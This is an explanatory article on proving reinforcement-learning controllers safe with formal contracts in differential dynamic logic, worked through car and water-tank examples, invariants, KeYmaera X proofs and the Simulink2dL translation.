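# Verifying safe behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents with formal contracts

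## What has to be proved when a learning agent controls a physical system?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make decisions by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, and a number called the reward scores the result. Over many trials, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, so that the total reward rises. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this in the standard way, as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the work it surveys, the policy is a deep neural network, a function with so many adjustable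 numbers that nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

When the agent controls a robot, a pump or a car, its surroundings include a physical process, which control engineers call the plant. Differential equations describe how the plant changes. For example, a car's position changes at a rate equal to its velocity, and the water level in a tank changes at a rate proportional to inflow minus outflow. At each decision, the agent reads the sensors and sets a motor or a valve, and that setting stays in force until the next decision. The time between two consecutive decisions is the sample time, T.

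A hybrid system combines discrete steps of computation with continuous physical change. Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, gives cars, aircraft, trains and robots as typical cases. An ordinary program changes its variables only when an instruction executes, so a proof about it can go from one instruction to the next. Hybrid systems are harder to verify, mainly because the physical part keeps moving between the steps of computation. Suppose a car is 1 metre from a wall and rolls towards it at 3 metres per second, and the agent responds with an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared away from the wall. After t seconds the distance to the wall is 1 − 3t + 1.5t² metres. If the agent makes a decision every two seconds, a check at the first two decisions finds the car 1 metre from the wall both times. But the formula gives −0.5 after one second, which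 means that the car hits the wall between the checks.

A proof has to cover the whole curve, because checking more instants still leaves infinitely many unchecked. For most differential equations, no explicit formula for the curve exists. Platzer also notes that verifying hybrid systems is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can correctly decide every safety claim about every hybrid system. People therefore do part of the work by hand, with the help of a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The most relevant one here is KeYmaera X, which Platzer's group develops for hybrid systems.

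### The safety question

A safety property rules out a set of unsafe states, such as "the car is inside the wall" or "two cars overlap". For a hybrid system with an agent in it, the question is whether the system avoids that set from every permitted start, for every behaviour of the environment that the model allows, and at every instant from then on. In symbols, with X₀ for the permitted starts and E for the allowed environment behaviours:

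for all s₀ ∈ X₀, all e ∈ E and all t ≥ 0: s(t) ∉ S_unsafe

Marzari and colleagues state the condition without e, for a known and deterministic environment, but traffic is neither. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) let the other car on a single-lane road change its acceleration arbitrarily often, to any value within its physical limits. They also exclude starting states from which no controller could avoid a crash.

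A high average reward does not prove that an agent is safe. Suppose one policy earns 10 points in 999 runs out of 1,000 and loses 100 points in a crash in the other, while a careful policy earns 9.5 points every time. The crashing policy averages 9.89 points, so training to maximise average reward will favour it. A heavier penalty lowers the crash rate at which this happens, but under any finite penalty, a crash that is rare enough barely changes the average.

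An agent can have a low failure rate in simulation and still be unsafe, as Prebet and colleagues showed. They trained a small network to drive behind another car, in a simulator where the surrounding cars often made emergency stops. It did not crash in 1,000 simulated runs with a braking car ahead. They then ran NCubeV, a tool that searches all of a network's possible inputs, and after 1.9 hours it returned 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network chose an action outside the proven-safe set. Simulations from representative points of those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking car ahead. The random starts in the first test had missed these regions. Zero crashes in 1,000 runs supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a crash rate below roughly 0.3 per cent, but only for starts drawn the same way.

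Some methods prove safety only for a limited time. They compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Marzari and colleagues point out that these sets become more conservative as the horizon grows. A proof that covers ten seconds also doesn't establish safety after that, which is a problem for a machine with no fixed stopping time. Testing each decision in isolation against a plausible local standard isn't enough either, because small errors can add up over a long run. A contract is meant to provide a condition on single decisions that guarantees safety indefinitely, which makes checking them one at a time much more useful.

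### Contracts

The idea of a contract comes from software engineering. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, trace it to Floyd–Hoare logic, which describes code by the conditions that hold before and after it runs, and to "design by contract", which Bertrand Meyer popularised. Work on contracts for physical systems grew rapidly in the 2000s. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compare a contract to a part's datasheet, which lists the conditions of use and what the part will deliver under them.

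*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) formally defines contracts using sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a full record of the system's variables. A component M is the set of behaviours it can show. A contract is a pair (A, G) of such sets, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. An environment fits the contract if all its behaviours lie in A, and M satisfies the contract if M, combined with any such environment, shows only behaviours in G. Since A is itself the largest fitting environment, this condition is equivalent to M ∩ A ⊆ G, which means that every behaviour of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee.

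Prebet and colleagues introduce their method with a deliberately simple model of a car, also used here. The car's position p must stay positive, and the controller sets its velocity v instantly. A contract could assume that p is positive when the controller chooses a velocity and that it will choose again within T seconds. The controller would then have to guarantee that p + T·v > 0. If p is 3 metres and T is 0.5 seconds, the contract allows any velocity above −6 metres per second.

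When its assumption fails, a contract requires nothing. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) defines a contract as holding on an infinite run if the assumption is violated or the guarantee holds throughout. Taken literally, this would allow a breach of the assumption in the tenth minute to excuse a breach of the guarantee in the first. The paper's definition of a correct implementation is stricter and better suited to a controller, because it requires the outputs to meet the guarantee for as long as the assumption has held so far.

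One contract refines another if it assumes no more and promises no less. For C = (A, G) and C′ = (A′, G′), Incer and colleagues define C ≤ C′ by two conditions, with ¬A for the behaviours outside A:

A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′

Every component that satisfies C then satisfies C′ as well, and can take the place of a component built for C′. Take a version of the car contract for T = 1 second. It assumes less than the half-second version, since it tolerates later decisions, and at 3 metres it allows only velocities above −3 rather than above −6. It refines the half-second contract, so an agent built for the slower clock is safe to use with the faster one. The reverse substitution could put the car through the wall. (Terms vary: *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls this relation dominance and keeps "refinement" for an implementation with fewer behaviours than another,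 a sense that returns below.)

A contract can also be worthless even though every component satisfies it. If A is empty, so is M ∩ A, and the empty set lies inside any G. Benveniste and colleagues exclude this case by calling a contract compatible only if at least one environment fits it. But an assumption can be free of contradiction and still never come true in the system at hand, which makes the contract vacuous. *LASA* (2025), a paper on hardware verification, gives the example of the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody sends a request. Similarly, a highway contract that assumes the car ahead never brakes would guarantee nothing in a traffic jam, even if its proof were correct. The opposite defect is a guarantee that no action can meet. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if at least one component satisfies it.

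### A notation for decisions and physics

Proving anything about contracts for hybrid systems requires a language that can express both control decisions and differential equations, such as differential dynamic logic (dL). dL describes a system as a hybrid program and has formulas about what holds after that program runs. The eight constructs in the table are enough here; α and β stand for programs, φ and ψ for formulas, and θ for an arithmetic expression.

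| Notation | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| `x := θ` | assignment | x takes the value of θ |
| `x := *` | free choice | x takes any real value |
| `?ψ` | test | continue if ψ is true now; otherwise this run does not count |
| `{x' = θ & ψ}` | differential equation with a domain | x changes at rate θ for any length of time during which ψ stays true |
| `α; β` | sequence | run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | choice | run either α or β |
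| `α*` | repetition | run α any number of times, including none |
| `[α]φ` | after all runs | φ is true after every run of α |

These can be combined with the usual logical symbols ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then"). A safety claim typically has the form ψ → [α]φ, which means that φ is true after every run of α that starts in a state where ψ is true. Prebet and colleagues write the controller, the plant and the claim for the crude car as follows.

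```
ctrl   =  v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)
plant  =  t := 0; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}
claim:    T > 0 ∧ p > 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0
```

The controller picks any velocity that passes the test. A clock t then starts from zero, and the car moves at that velocity for at most T seconds before the loop repeats.

A property that holds "after all runs" also holds at every instant during them, which avoids the trouble with the wall. Platzer explains that a differential equation may stop at any moment and a repetition after any round. A run may therefore end 0.37 seconds after a decision, and the formula covers that instant too.

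The domain t ≤ T makes this a time-triggered model. An event-triggered model instead has a domain that stops the motion just before something critical happens, so that the controller can act then. Platzer observes that event-triggered models are easier to verify and time-triggered ones easier to build. An agent with a sample time is time-triggered, so the test in `ctrl` has to account for the next T seconds of motion, rather than check only whether p is positive now.

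Tests need care because runs that fail them are excluded from the claim. If no velocity could ever pass the test in `ctrl`, the only runs left would be those that end before the first decision, and the claim would be true of a controller that cannot act. This is the same vacuity problem, now arising inside the logic. The crude car avoids it because v = 0 passes whenever p is positive.

### Envelopes and invariants

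The program `ctrl` is a control envelope, a model that specifies which actions are permitted and leaves the choice among them open. A single proof about it covers every controller that takes only permitted actions, including a cautious one, one that always picks the edge of the permitted range, and a neural network that has not been trained yet.

An invariant makes a proof over unlimited time possible. It is a condition that holds at the start and that every round of the loop preserves. For the crude car, the invariant is p > 0, assuming T > 0. If p is positive and the controller has picked v with p + T·v > 0, the position t seconds later is p + t·v. For v ≥ 0, this is at least p. For v < 0, it is smallest at t = T, where it is still positive because p + T·v > 0. So p > 0 holds throughout the round and at the start of the next one, and the same argument applies to every later round.

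Here the invariant and the safety property are the same, but they differ for a car that has to brake instead of setting its velocity directly. In Platzer's example, a car that brakes with deceleration b must not pass a point m. From speed v it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so his condition is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), where x is the car's position. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 metres. A car travelling at that speed 30 metres short of m has not yet passed m, but no action can stop it in time. "The car has not passed m" is therefore not an invariant, and much of the skill in this kind of verification is in finding the stronger condition that is.

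Once an invariant is known, an envelope can be turned into a contract for the agent. The contract assumes that the current state satisfies the invariant and that the model's limits, such as the sample time, hold. It guarantees that the chosen action passes the envelope's test. Prebet and colleagues obtain p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the velocity that the agent returns. The contract is slightly more lenient than the envelope because it does not restrict the agent in states outside the invariant, but the system never reaches those states in the model.

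Safety then passes from the envelope to the agent by refinement, this time between programs. γ ≤ α means that α can reach every state that γ can reach. If all runs of α from some set of starting states are safe, and γ refines α from those states, then all runs of γ from them are safe too. The proof doesn't ensure that the agent is useful, since a car that always picks v = 0 satisfies the contract but never moves. Progress has to come from the reward, which is one reason why Prebet and colleagues recommend envelopes that permit as much as a proof can certify.

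### Three obligations

Before any of this supports a claim about a car on a road, three separate things have to be true.

The contract must be strong enough that an agent that satisfies it never enters an unsafe state, whatever the environment does within the model. For the crude car, this is the dL claim above. For the highway car, Prebet and colleagues proved the corresponding claim in KeYmaera X. They left the speed limit, car length and reaction time as symbols, so the result holds for any values within the model's stated constraints. The envelope proof does not refer to a trained network, so nobody has to repeat it when the network changes.

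The agent must keep the contract. A monitor can check each action as the system runs, a shield can remove forbidden actions, or a proof can show in advance that the network never chooses a forbidden action from a state in the invariant. The network with 11,059 bad regions failed this requirement, though nothing was wrong with the contract.

The model must match the physical system. Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch even in simulation, because the simulator for their case study did not follow its written specification. In the specification, "brake" slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default set-up it lowered a target speed by one step, for instance from 20 to 15, so a car driving at 10 would speed up. A proof based on the specification does not apply to that simulator, even if the proof is correct and the agent obeys its contract. One can also write the requirement that the model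 match the system as a refinement, with the real plant in place of γ and the model in place of α. Measurements can show that this requirement fails, but no proof can show that it holds, because the real plant is not a formula.

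## What does a contract for a learning agent say?

The crude car has a one-line contract because its model is only a few lines long. Industrial control systems are much larger, and engineers often build them in Simulink, a graphical language from MathWorks in which blocks compute values and pass them along wires to other blocks. An add-on, the Reinforcement Learning Toolbox, provides a block that contains an agent and runs it once per sample time. Proving anything about such a model in dL requires a hybrid program for every block. Writing one is feasible for a block that adds two numbers or integrates a signal, but much harder for the agent, whose behaviour comes from trial and error and may change with the next round of training.

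Adelt, Liebrenz and Herber (2021), in *Formal Verification of Intelligent Hybrid Systems that are Modeled with Simulink*, replace the agent in the model with a hybrid contract that captures only the safety-relevant part of its behaviour, then prove that the resulting system is safe. The contract is a pair of dL formulas, (φ_in, φ_out). The first states what the component may assume about its inputs, and the second what it guarantees about its outputs and the resulting trajectories. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) defines contracts more generally, with one set of values for the inputs and separate guarantee sets for the internal state and the outputs. In the weaker sense, a system satisfies such a contract if its state and outputs stay in their sets for as long as the inputs stay in theirs.

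The Münster group also uses hybrid contracts for components that don't learn. Its project page, *Service-oriented Abstraction and Verification of Hybrid Simulink Models with Simulink2dL*, lists proofs for a drug infusion pump, with separate properties for the controller, the pump, the drug tank and the power source. For an ordinary component, the engineer translates the blocks into dL, proves in KeYmaera X that they satisfy the contract, and then replaces the blocks with the contract. A learning agent has no dL program to check against the contract, so the engineer can't do this proof. The contract is then a rule for the agent to follow, and Adelt and colleagues use monitors, which they derive automatically from the contract, to make sure that it does.

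The system proof does not depend on the training algorithm. But φ_out may refer only to quantities available when the agent decides, since otherwise no monitor could evaluate it in time.

### The water tank

Suppose an agent manages a tank that supplies a town. Water flows in at rate i, and the town draws it out at rate d, the demand, both in metres of water level per second. The level h follows h′ = i − d and must never fall below h_min. At each decision, the agent sets a supply limit s, and until the next decision the demand can take any value from 0 to s. This example is based on the Münster group's water distribution model, in which the agent also chooses the inflow. Here the agent can only measure the inflow, which is never negative and stays constant between decisions.

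The agent doesn't know how much water the town will want over the next few seconds, but it does know the most that the town can take. The worst-case reaction is that the town draws the full limit for the whole sample time. After τ seconds, the level is then h + τ(i − s), and any smaller demand would leave more. This worst case is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one of its two ends. The level at the start is acceptable by assumption, which leaves only the level after T seconds to check:

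h + T(i − s) ≥ h_min

Solving for s gives s ≤ i + (h − h_min)/T. The limit can be at most the inflow plus the rate that would use up the reserve in one sample time. With h = 1.5 m, h_min = 1.0 m, T = 10 s and i = 0.02 m/s, the largest permitted limit is 0.07 m/s. If the agent picks 0.06 m/s, the level after ten seconds is at least 1.1 m. A limit of 0.09 m/s could bring the level down to 0.8 m, so the contract forbids it, even though the town might draw very little.

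In the hybrid contract, φ_in is h ≥ h_min ∧ i ≥ 0, and φ_out is s ≥ 0 ∧ h + T(i − s) ≥ h_min. The following program replaces the agent with the contract, where c is the time since the last decision. `if (ψ) {α}` runs α when ψ is true and otherwise does nothing.

```
agent   =  if (c ≥ T) { s := *; ?(s ≥ 0 ∧ h + T·(i − s) ≥ h_min); c := 0 }
demand  =  d := *; ?(0 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ s)
plant   =  {h' = i − d, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}
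system  =  (agent; demand; plant)*
```

The `if` separates when the agent decides from how often the loop runs. A differential equation in dL may stop at any moment, so the loop can run many times between two decisions, with a new demand each time. The model therefore covers a town whose demand jumps up and down hundreds of times in ten seconds.

### The threshold pattern and the rest of the catalogue

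Writing contracts takes expertise and a lot of manual work, and many of them solve similar problems. Adelt, Brettschneider and Herber (2022), in *Reusable Contracts for Safe Integration of Reinforcement Learning in Hybrid Systems*, therefore identified verification problems that recur in systems with learning agents and wrote a contract pattern for each. The tank contract is an instance of their threshold pattern, which applies when a safety-critical variable has to stay on one side of a fixed value θ. The agent must choose its action so that the variable stays there until the next decision, whatever the environment does. For a lower threshold, one can write this as

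worst(x, a, τ) ≥ θ for all τ from 0 to T

where x is the current state, a the chosen action, and worst(x, a, τ) the lowest value that the variable can have τ seconds after the decision.

To use the pattern, an engineer has to supply the variable, the threshold, the sample time and the worst-case reaction. The worst-case reaction is usually the hardest to supply, because it requires a bound on the solutions of the differential equations. Checking the level at τ = T was enough for the tank, but a check at τ = T isn't always enough. The car from the introduction is 1 metre from the wall at both decisions and hits it in between, so a contract that checked the position only at τ = T would permit the car's action.

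The University of Münster page sorts the proofs for the 2022 catalogue by pattern. An adaptive cruise control illustrates the threshold pattern. A water tank and a temperature control use the range pattern, and the temperature control also has a proof for "range recovery". A water distribution system and a robot use the resilience pattern, which deals with disruptions such as pump failures. According to the page, the range and resilience proofs are also threshold proofs.

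For ranges, the reason is that a range is two thresholds. Suppose the water level in the tank must also not rise above h_max = 2.0 m. The worst-case reaction for this bound is that the town draws nothing, which gives the condition h + T·i ≤ h_max. At 1.5 m, the inflow may be at most 0.05 m/s. The supply limit s does not appear in this condition, so an agent that controls only s cannot prevent an overflow, and the contract must also cover the inflow valve. A single action must satisfy both conditions, even though their opposite worst cases cannot happen at the same time.

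Range recovery applies when a variable has left its range and has to return. No action can then meet the threshold contract's guarantee if the tank is at 0.7 m, because even s = 0 raises the level only to 0.9 m after ten seconds. The group's later work on resilience handles recovery by requiring the variable to rise by at least a fixed amount at every decision. For the tank, a required rise of 0.1 m per decision means T(i − s) ≥ 0.1, or s ≤ 0.01 m/s. From 0.7 m, the level then returns to 1.0 m after at most three decisions. Unlike a safety guarantee, which rules out a bad event, this guarantee requires a good event to happen. It also depends on conditions that the agent may not control, such as a working pump.

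Users of a pattern still have to write logic, but *Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language* (Adelt, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) adds templates that turn restricted English into such contracts.

### A permitted action in every state

In the tank, the agent can always close the supply by choosing s = 0. If the level is at least h_min and the inflow isn't negative, then h + T·i ≥ h_min, so this action satisfies the contract in every state where the assumption holds. A contract without such an action can have a correct proof, but it does not make the real system safe.

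Suppose a hospital in the town must always be able to draw 0.03 m/s, and an engineer adds s ≥ 0.03 to the guarantee. At 1.5 m, the agent can still choose any limit from 0.03 to 0.07. If it chooses 0.065 and the town draws all of it, the level falls to 1.05 m after ten seconds. The largest limit that keeps the tank above its minimum is then 0.025, so no value of s satisfies both conditions. The same happens at every level from 1.0 m up to, but not including, 1.1 m.

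In the dL model, the run gets stuck here because the agent's test fails for every s and the plant cannot continue with its clock at T. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the meaning of a hybrid program is the set of states it can reach. A stuck run adds no further states, so the lowest level in the model is still at least 1.0 m, and KeYmaera X can correctly prove that the level never falls below the minimum. In the real tank, however, the hospital keeps drawing 0.03 m/s, and the level sinks by a centimetre per second and passes the minimum five seconds later. A shield can't prevent this, because it has no permitted action to substitute.

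To rule this out, one needs a second proof. dL has a companion to [α]φ, written ⟨α⟩φ, which means that φ is true after at least one run of α. The formula

φ_in → ⟨s := *; ?φ_out⟩ true

then states that whenever the assumption holds, some choice of s passes the test. For the original tank, s = 0 proves it. With the hospital, the formula is false, and no cleverer contract can repair it. If the hospital draws 0.03 m/s and only 0.02 flows in, a reserve of half a metre lasts 50 seconds, whatever the agent does. The town has to find more water or drop one of its requirements.

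A contract can permit actions that leave the agent with no safe action later. This does not happen with the tank, because closing a valve takes effect immediately, but a moving car needs time to stop. Platzer's car, for example, brakes at 5 m/s² and must not pass a point m. Suppose T is one second and the contract requires only that the car does not pass m before the next decision. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from m, the agent may hold its speed, and it may do so again at 40 metres. At 20 metres it brakes as hard as it can and reaches the next decision 2.5 metres from m, travelling at 15 metres per second. Even under full braking, the car would travel another 12.5 metres in the next second, so no action satisfies the contract, although the agent has followed it at every step.

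The agent should have braked at 40 metres, exactly its stopping distance. The threshold pattern gives the right contract if the safety-critical variable is the spare distance, m − x − v²/(2b), and the threshold is zero. Here x is the car's position, v its speed and b its braking deceleration. The spare distance is 20 metres at the first decision and zero at the second, so the contract requires full braking at the second. Under full braking, the distance to m and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the spare distance stays constant. The contract therefore permits braking in every state the car can reach. The pattern doesn't help an engineer find this variable, and finding it requires the same insight as finding an invariant.

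Ensuring that the agent always has a safe action can also mean weakening the safety property. The Münster group's factory robot has to keep a minimum distance from other moving machines, which the group calls opponents. The robot can't always do this, because an opponent can drive up to it while it stands still. The contract therefore permits stopping as well as any speed that keeps the distance. This gives the robot a permitted action in every state, but the proof then shows only that the robot keeps its distance or is standing still. Ruling out all collisions also depends on how the opponents behave, and the University of Münster page lists separate contracts for them, one of which concerns collisions with the robot.

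### Contracts that are too strict or too loose

A contract's permissiveness is how many of the truly safe actions it allows. For the tank at 1.5 m, the truly safe limits are exactly those up to 0.07 m/s. Under these limits, the tank level is still at least 1.0 m at the agent's next decision, and the agent can close the supply from there. Under a higher limit, the town could drain the tank below its minimum before that decision. The contract is therefore as permissive as possible for this model. An engineer could easily have written a different one, so the table compares five conditions at h = 1.5 m. Its last column assumes that the agent chooses the largest permitted limit and the town uses all of it.

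| Condition | Largest permitted s | Level after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| h + T(i − s) ≥ h_min | 0.07 m/s | 1.0 m |
| the same without the inflow: h − T·s ≥ h_min | 0.05 m/s | 1.2 m |
| the same as the first, but written for T = 60 s | 0.028 m/s | 1.42 m |
| demand taken as half the limit: h + T(i − s/2) ≥ h_min | 0.14 m/s | 0.3 m |
| present level only: h ≥ h_min | no limit | possibly an empty tank |

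The second and third conditions are safe but needlessly strict. If the fire brigade needs 0.07 m/s for ten seconds to fight a fire, the contract that ignores the inflow allows only 0.05 m/s. If demand then stays at the limit, the level settles at 1.2 m, and the town never gets to use the last 20 centimetres above the minimum. Long-run supply is the same whether or not the contract counts the inflow, because it equals the inflow of 0.02 m/s, but ignoring the inflow reduces the supply available during peaks in demand, which the tank is meant to cover. Under the contract written for 60 seconds, the reserve drains even more slowly, by at most a sixth of what remains at each decision.

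A strict contract also limits what the agent can learn. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that safety models often allow several actions, and that reinforcement learning is well suited to choosing among them in pursuit of other goals. If the contract permitted only s = 0, the tank would be safe, but there would be no reason to train an agent because it would have no choices to make.

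Adding a safety margin only to the guarantee can leave the agent without a permitted action. Suppose an engineer raises the minimum level in the guarantee to 1.3 m but leaves it at 1.0 m in the assumption. If the tank starts at 1.05 m, closing the supply raises the level only to 1.25 m after ten seconds, so no action satisfies the contract. The margin has to be added to the assumption and the permitted starting levels as well.

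The last two conditions in the table are too loose. An agent could obey the fourth and still leave 0.3 m in the tank, because half the limit may be a fair estimate of demand but is not the worst case. The fifth checks the level only at the moment of decision, not during the next ten seconds. Neither condition can be used to prove the tank safe, since the model contains runs that end below the minimum. A condition that is too strict is harder to notice, because the safety proof still succeeds. An engineer would have to check for this separately, for instance by comparing the contract with the full set of safe actions or by measuring how often a monitor rejects harmless ones.

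Even the most permissive contract can be too cautious, because it treats the worst case as if it happened every time. If the town drew the full limit for ten seconds only once in a century, the contract would still forbid 0.09 m/s at 1.5 m. An engineer could assume a lower peak demand, but the guarantee would then fail whenever the town exceeded it. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis for Safe and Resilient Intelligent Hybrid Systems* (Blohm, Herber and Remke, 2024) notes that contracts usually leave out all quantitative information, which makes the results "imprecise and overly pessimistic", and that there is no established way to include statistical information in a contract.

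## How is the whole system proved safe with the contract in place of the agent?

In the tank model, the program `agent` can pick any supply limit that the contract permits. By the substitution argument, if the water level stays above the minimum for every such pick, it also stays above the minimum for any particular agent that satisfies the contract.

### Why one proof covers every agent

dL turns the agent's freedom into the words "for every". In dL, [s := \*]P means that P is true for every value of s, and [?ψ]P means that P is true if ψ is. For an agent with the guarantee φ_out, these two rules combine to

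[s := \*; ?φ_out] P ↔ for every s: (φ_out → P)

where P is whatever has to be true after the decision. A trained network returns one value of s in each state. If that value satisfies φ_out, the right-hand side already covers it, however the network arrived at it.

Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) uses this argument to carry a dL proof over to a learning agent, during training and afterwards. It describes learning as three sequences: the states, the actions, and what the agent has learned so far, such as the weights of its network. The weights, and so the policy, may change at every step, because the argument only needs each action to be permitted in the state where the agent takes it.

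The agent has to meet its guarantee only when the level is at least h_min, and the level stays there because the agent has met its guarantee at every earlier decision. The proof is therefore by induction. The level is at least h_min at the first decision by assumption, so the agent picks a permitted limit, so the level is at least h_min at the second decision, and so on. Platzer gives a refinement rule for loops with the same structure. To show that one loop refines another, it is enough to compare single rounds in states that the refining loop can reach. If the tank never gets down to 0.2 m, for example, there is no need to check what the network would do at that level.

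For the conclusion to apply to a real tank, six premises have to be true. Each leaves somebody with a job to do.

| Premise | For the tank | What has to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The model with the contract in it is safe | The level never falls below h_min, for any permitted s and any demand up to s | A proof in dL |
| The agent takes only permitted actions | Every s that it picks passes the test | A monitor or shield at run time, or a proof about the trained network |
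| A permitted action always exists | s = 0 passes whenever h ≥ h_min and i ≥ 0 | A second proof, with ⟨α⟩ instead of [α] |
| The model includes everything that the plant can do | Demand stays within the limit, inflow changes only at decisions, and decisions come on time | Measurements, and a monitor that compares them with the model |
| The agent knows the state | The gauge reads 1.5 m when the level is 1.5 m | A bound on the sensor error, built into the contract |
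| The system starts in a permitted state | The level is at least h_min at the start | A check before switching on |

The fourth premise requires only that the model include everything the plant can do. The model may also include behaviour that the plant never shows, such as a demand that jumps hundreds of times in ten seconds.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* makes similar assumptions, including that its object detector locates every relevant object to within a known distance ε, and calls them "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". Fulton and Platzer, however, consider discrepancies between the physical model and reality inevitable for physical systems in open environments. Their view seems closer to the truth for a tank with ageing pumps.

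The third premise fails for the tank with the hospital. Fulton and Platzer's theorem doesn't need this premise, because in their definition the learning process ends when the agent has no permitted action left. They add, however, that models where this happens are "often broken".

### The induction for the tank

Written out in dL, the claim about the tank is:

```
T > 0 ∧ i ≥ 0 ∧ c = T ∧ h ≥ h_min  →  [(agent; demand; plant)*] h ≥ h_min
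```

The clock c starts at T so that the agent makes a decision in the first round. The proof needs an invariant J that meets three conditions:

1. J is true at the start.
2. If J is true before a round, it is true after the round.
3. J implies the safety property, here h ≥ h_min.

h ≥ h_min cannot serve as J because it fails the second condition. A differential equation in dL may stop at any moment, so a round can begin between two decisions. Suppose the level is 1.0 m, the inflow is 0.02 m/s, the supply limit is 0.07 m/s, and the last decision was five seconds ago. The level is still acceptable, but the agent will not act for another five seconds, and in that time the town can draw the level down to 0.75 m, which is below h_min.

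The tank can't get into this state. The agent may set a limit of 0.07 m/s only when the level is 1.5 m or above, and five seconds later the level is still at least 1.25 m. But the second condition covers every state in which J is true, whether or not the system can reach it, so J has to be strong enough to exclude this state.

The contract already contains what is missing. At a decision, it requires the level to survive T seconds of the worst-case reaction. When c seconds have passed, only T − c seconds remain, so one can replace T with T − c:

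J:  h ≥ h_min  ∧  h + (T − c)(i − s) ≥ h_min

The left side of the second part is the forecast level at the next decision if the town draws the full limit until then. In the problematic state it is 1.0 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 m, so J is false there. Both parts apply the threshold pattern to the remaining time, the first at the present moment and the second at the next decision.

At the start, c = T, so no time remains and the forecast is just h. Both parts of J then reduce to h ≥ h_min, which is true by assumption. The value of s before the first decision does not matter.

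The decision step in `agent` is an `if`, which stands for a choice between two branches. When c < T, the agent does nothing, so J stays true. When c ≥ T, the agent picks a limit with h + T(i − s) ≥ h_min and resets c to 0. At c = 0, the second part of J is this inequality. The first part stays true because choosing a limit doesn't move any water. The proof uses the agent's guarantee only in this step.

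The town then sets its demand d. J does not contain d, so J stays true, and the test in `demand` adds the fact that d ≤ s.

One way to reason about the flow is to solve its differential equation and insert the solution, which for the tank is h + τ(i − d) after τ seconds. dL can also work without a solution, which most differential equations lack, by reasoning about rates of change. If a quantity starts at or above a bound and its rate of change is never negative, it stays at or above the bound. A formula proved this way is called a differential invariant.

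The level changes at the rate i − d. As T − c shrinks by one every second, the product (T − c)(i − s) changes at the rate −(i − s). The forecast therefore changes at the rate

(i − d) − (i − s) = s − d ≥ 0

and the second part of J stays true. At 1.5 m with a limit of 0.07 m/s, for example, the forecast starts at 1.0 m. If the town draws only 0.04 m/s, the forecast rises by 3 centimetres a second, because the water that the town leaves in the tank will still be there at the next decision.

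The first part, h ≥ h_min, needs two cases:

- **s > i.** The town may draw more than flows in, so the level can fall. Rearranged, the second part of J is h ≥ h_min + (T − c)(s − i). The domain of the differential equation ensures c ≤ T, so the added term is never negative and h ≥ h_min follows. Four seconds after the decision in the example, the level is at least 1.0 + 6 × 0.05 = 1.3 m.
- **s ≤ i.** The inflow covers even the largest demand. The level changes at the rate i − d, which is at least i − s and so never negative. Since the level was acceptable before, it still is.

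J needs both parts because the forecast alone would not be enough in the second case. A tank at 0.9 m with the supply closed has a forecast of 1.1 m at the start of the interval, but it is below the minimum now.

J contains the safety property as its first part, so the third condition is immediate and the proof is complete.

This proof does not use the assumption that the inflow i is at least 0. KeYmaera X would accept the same claim for a tank that leaks faster than it fills, with i = −0.01 m/s. If this tank started at 1.05 m, the level would fall to 0.95 m in ten seconds even with the supply closed. That is too low, so the contract permits no action and the model has no further runs. The assumption about the inflow is needed for the third premise in the table, which must be proved separately.

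The program also never changes i, although a real inflow varies. Putting `i := *; ?(i ≥ 0)` in front of the agent's choice lets the inflow take a new value at each decision. The proof still works, because the agent picks s for the new inflow, which makes the second part of J true again. The agent could also decide before T seconds have passed. The decision step of the proof never uses the condition c ≥ T, so one could replace it with a free choice.

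### From a Simulink model to a proof

The tank program is short enough to write by hand. For larger models, the Münster group developed Simulink2dL, an open-source tool that translates Simulink models into dL automatically. It handles blocks that compute at fixed times and blocks that change continuously, but not every Simulink block. In a Simulink model of the tank, an integrator block would add up inflow minus demand over time, which corresponds to the equation h′ = i − d. The simulation loop becomes a repetition in the dL program.

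Adelt and colleagues extended the translation to the agent block. The block becomes a program like `agent`, with its test taken from the contract. The domain c ≤ T stops the plant when a decision is due, so no run can skip a decision.

The translation leaves several things for a person to add. According to the Münster page, the transformed models do not contain the assumptions and guarantees needed to verify contracts. Someone also has to state the safety property and the permitted starting states, find J, and decide how the environment may behave. A simulation typically runs with one demand curve, whereas the proof must cover every demand the town could produce.

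KeYmaera X then works backwards from the claim. The user applies a rule, which replaces the claim with simpler subgoals, and continues until none are left. Two of the rules Platzer lists show how programs come apart:

- [α; β]P ↔ [α][β]P
- [α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P

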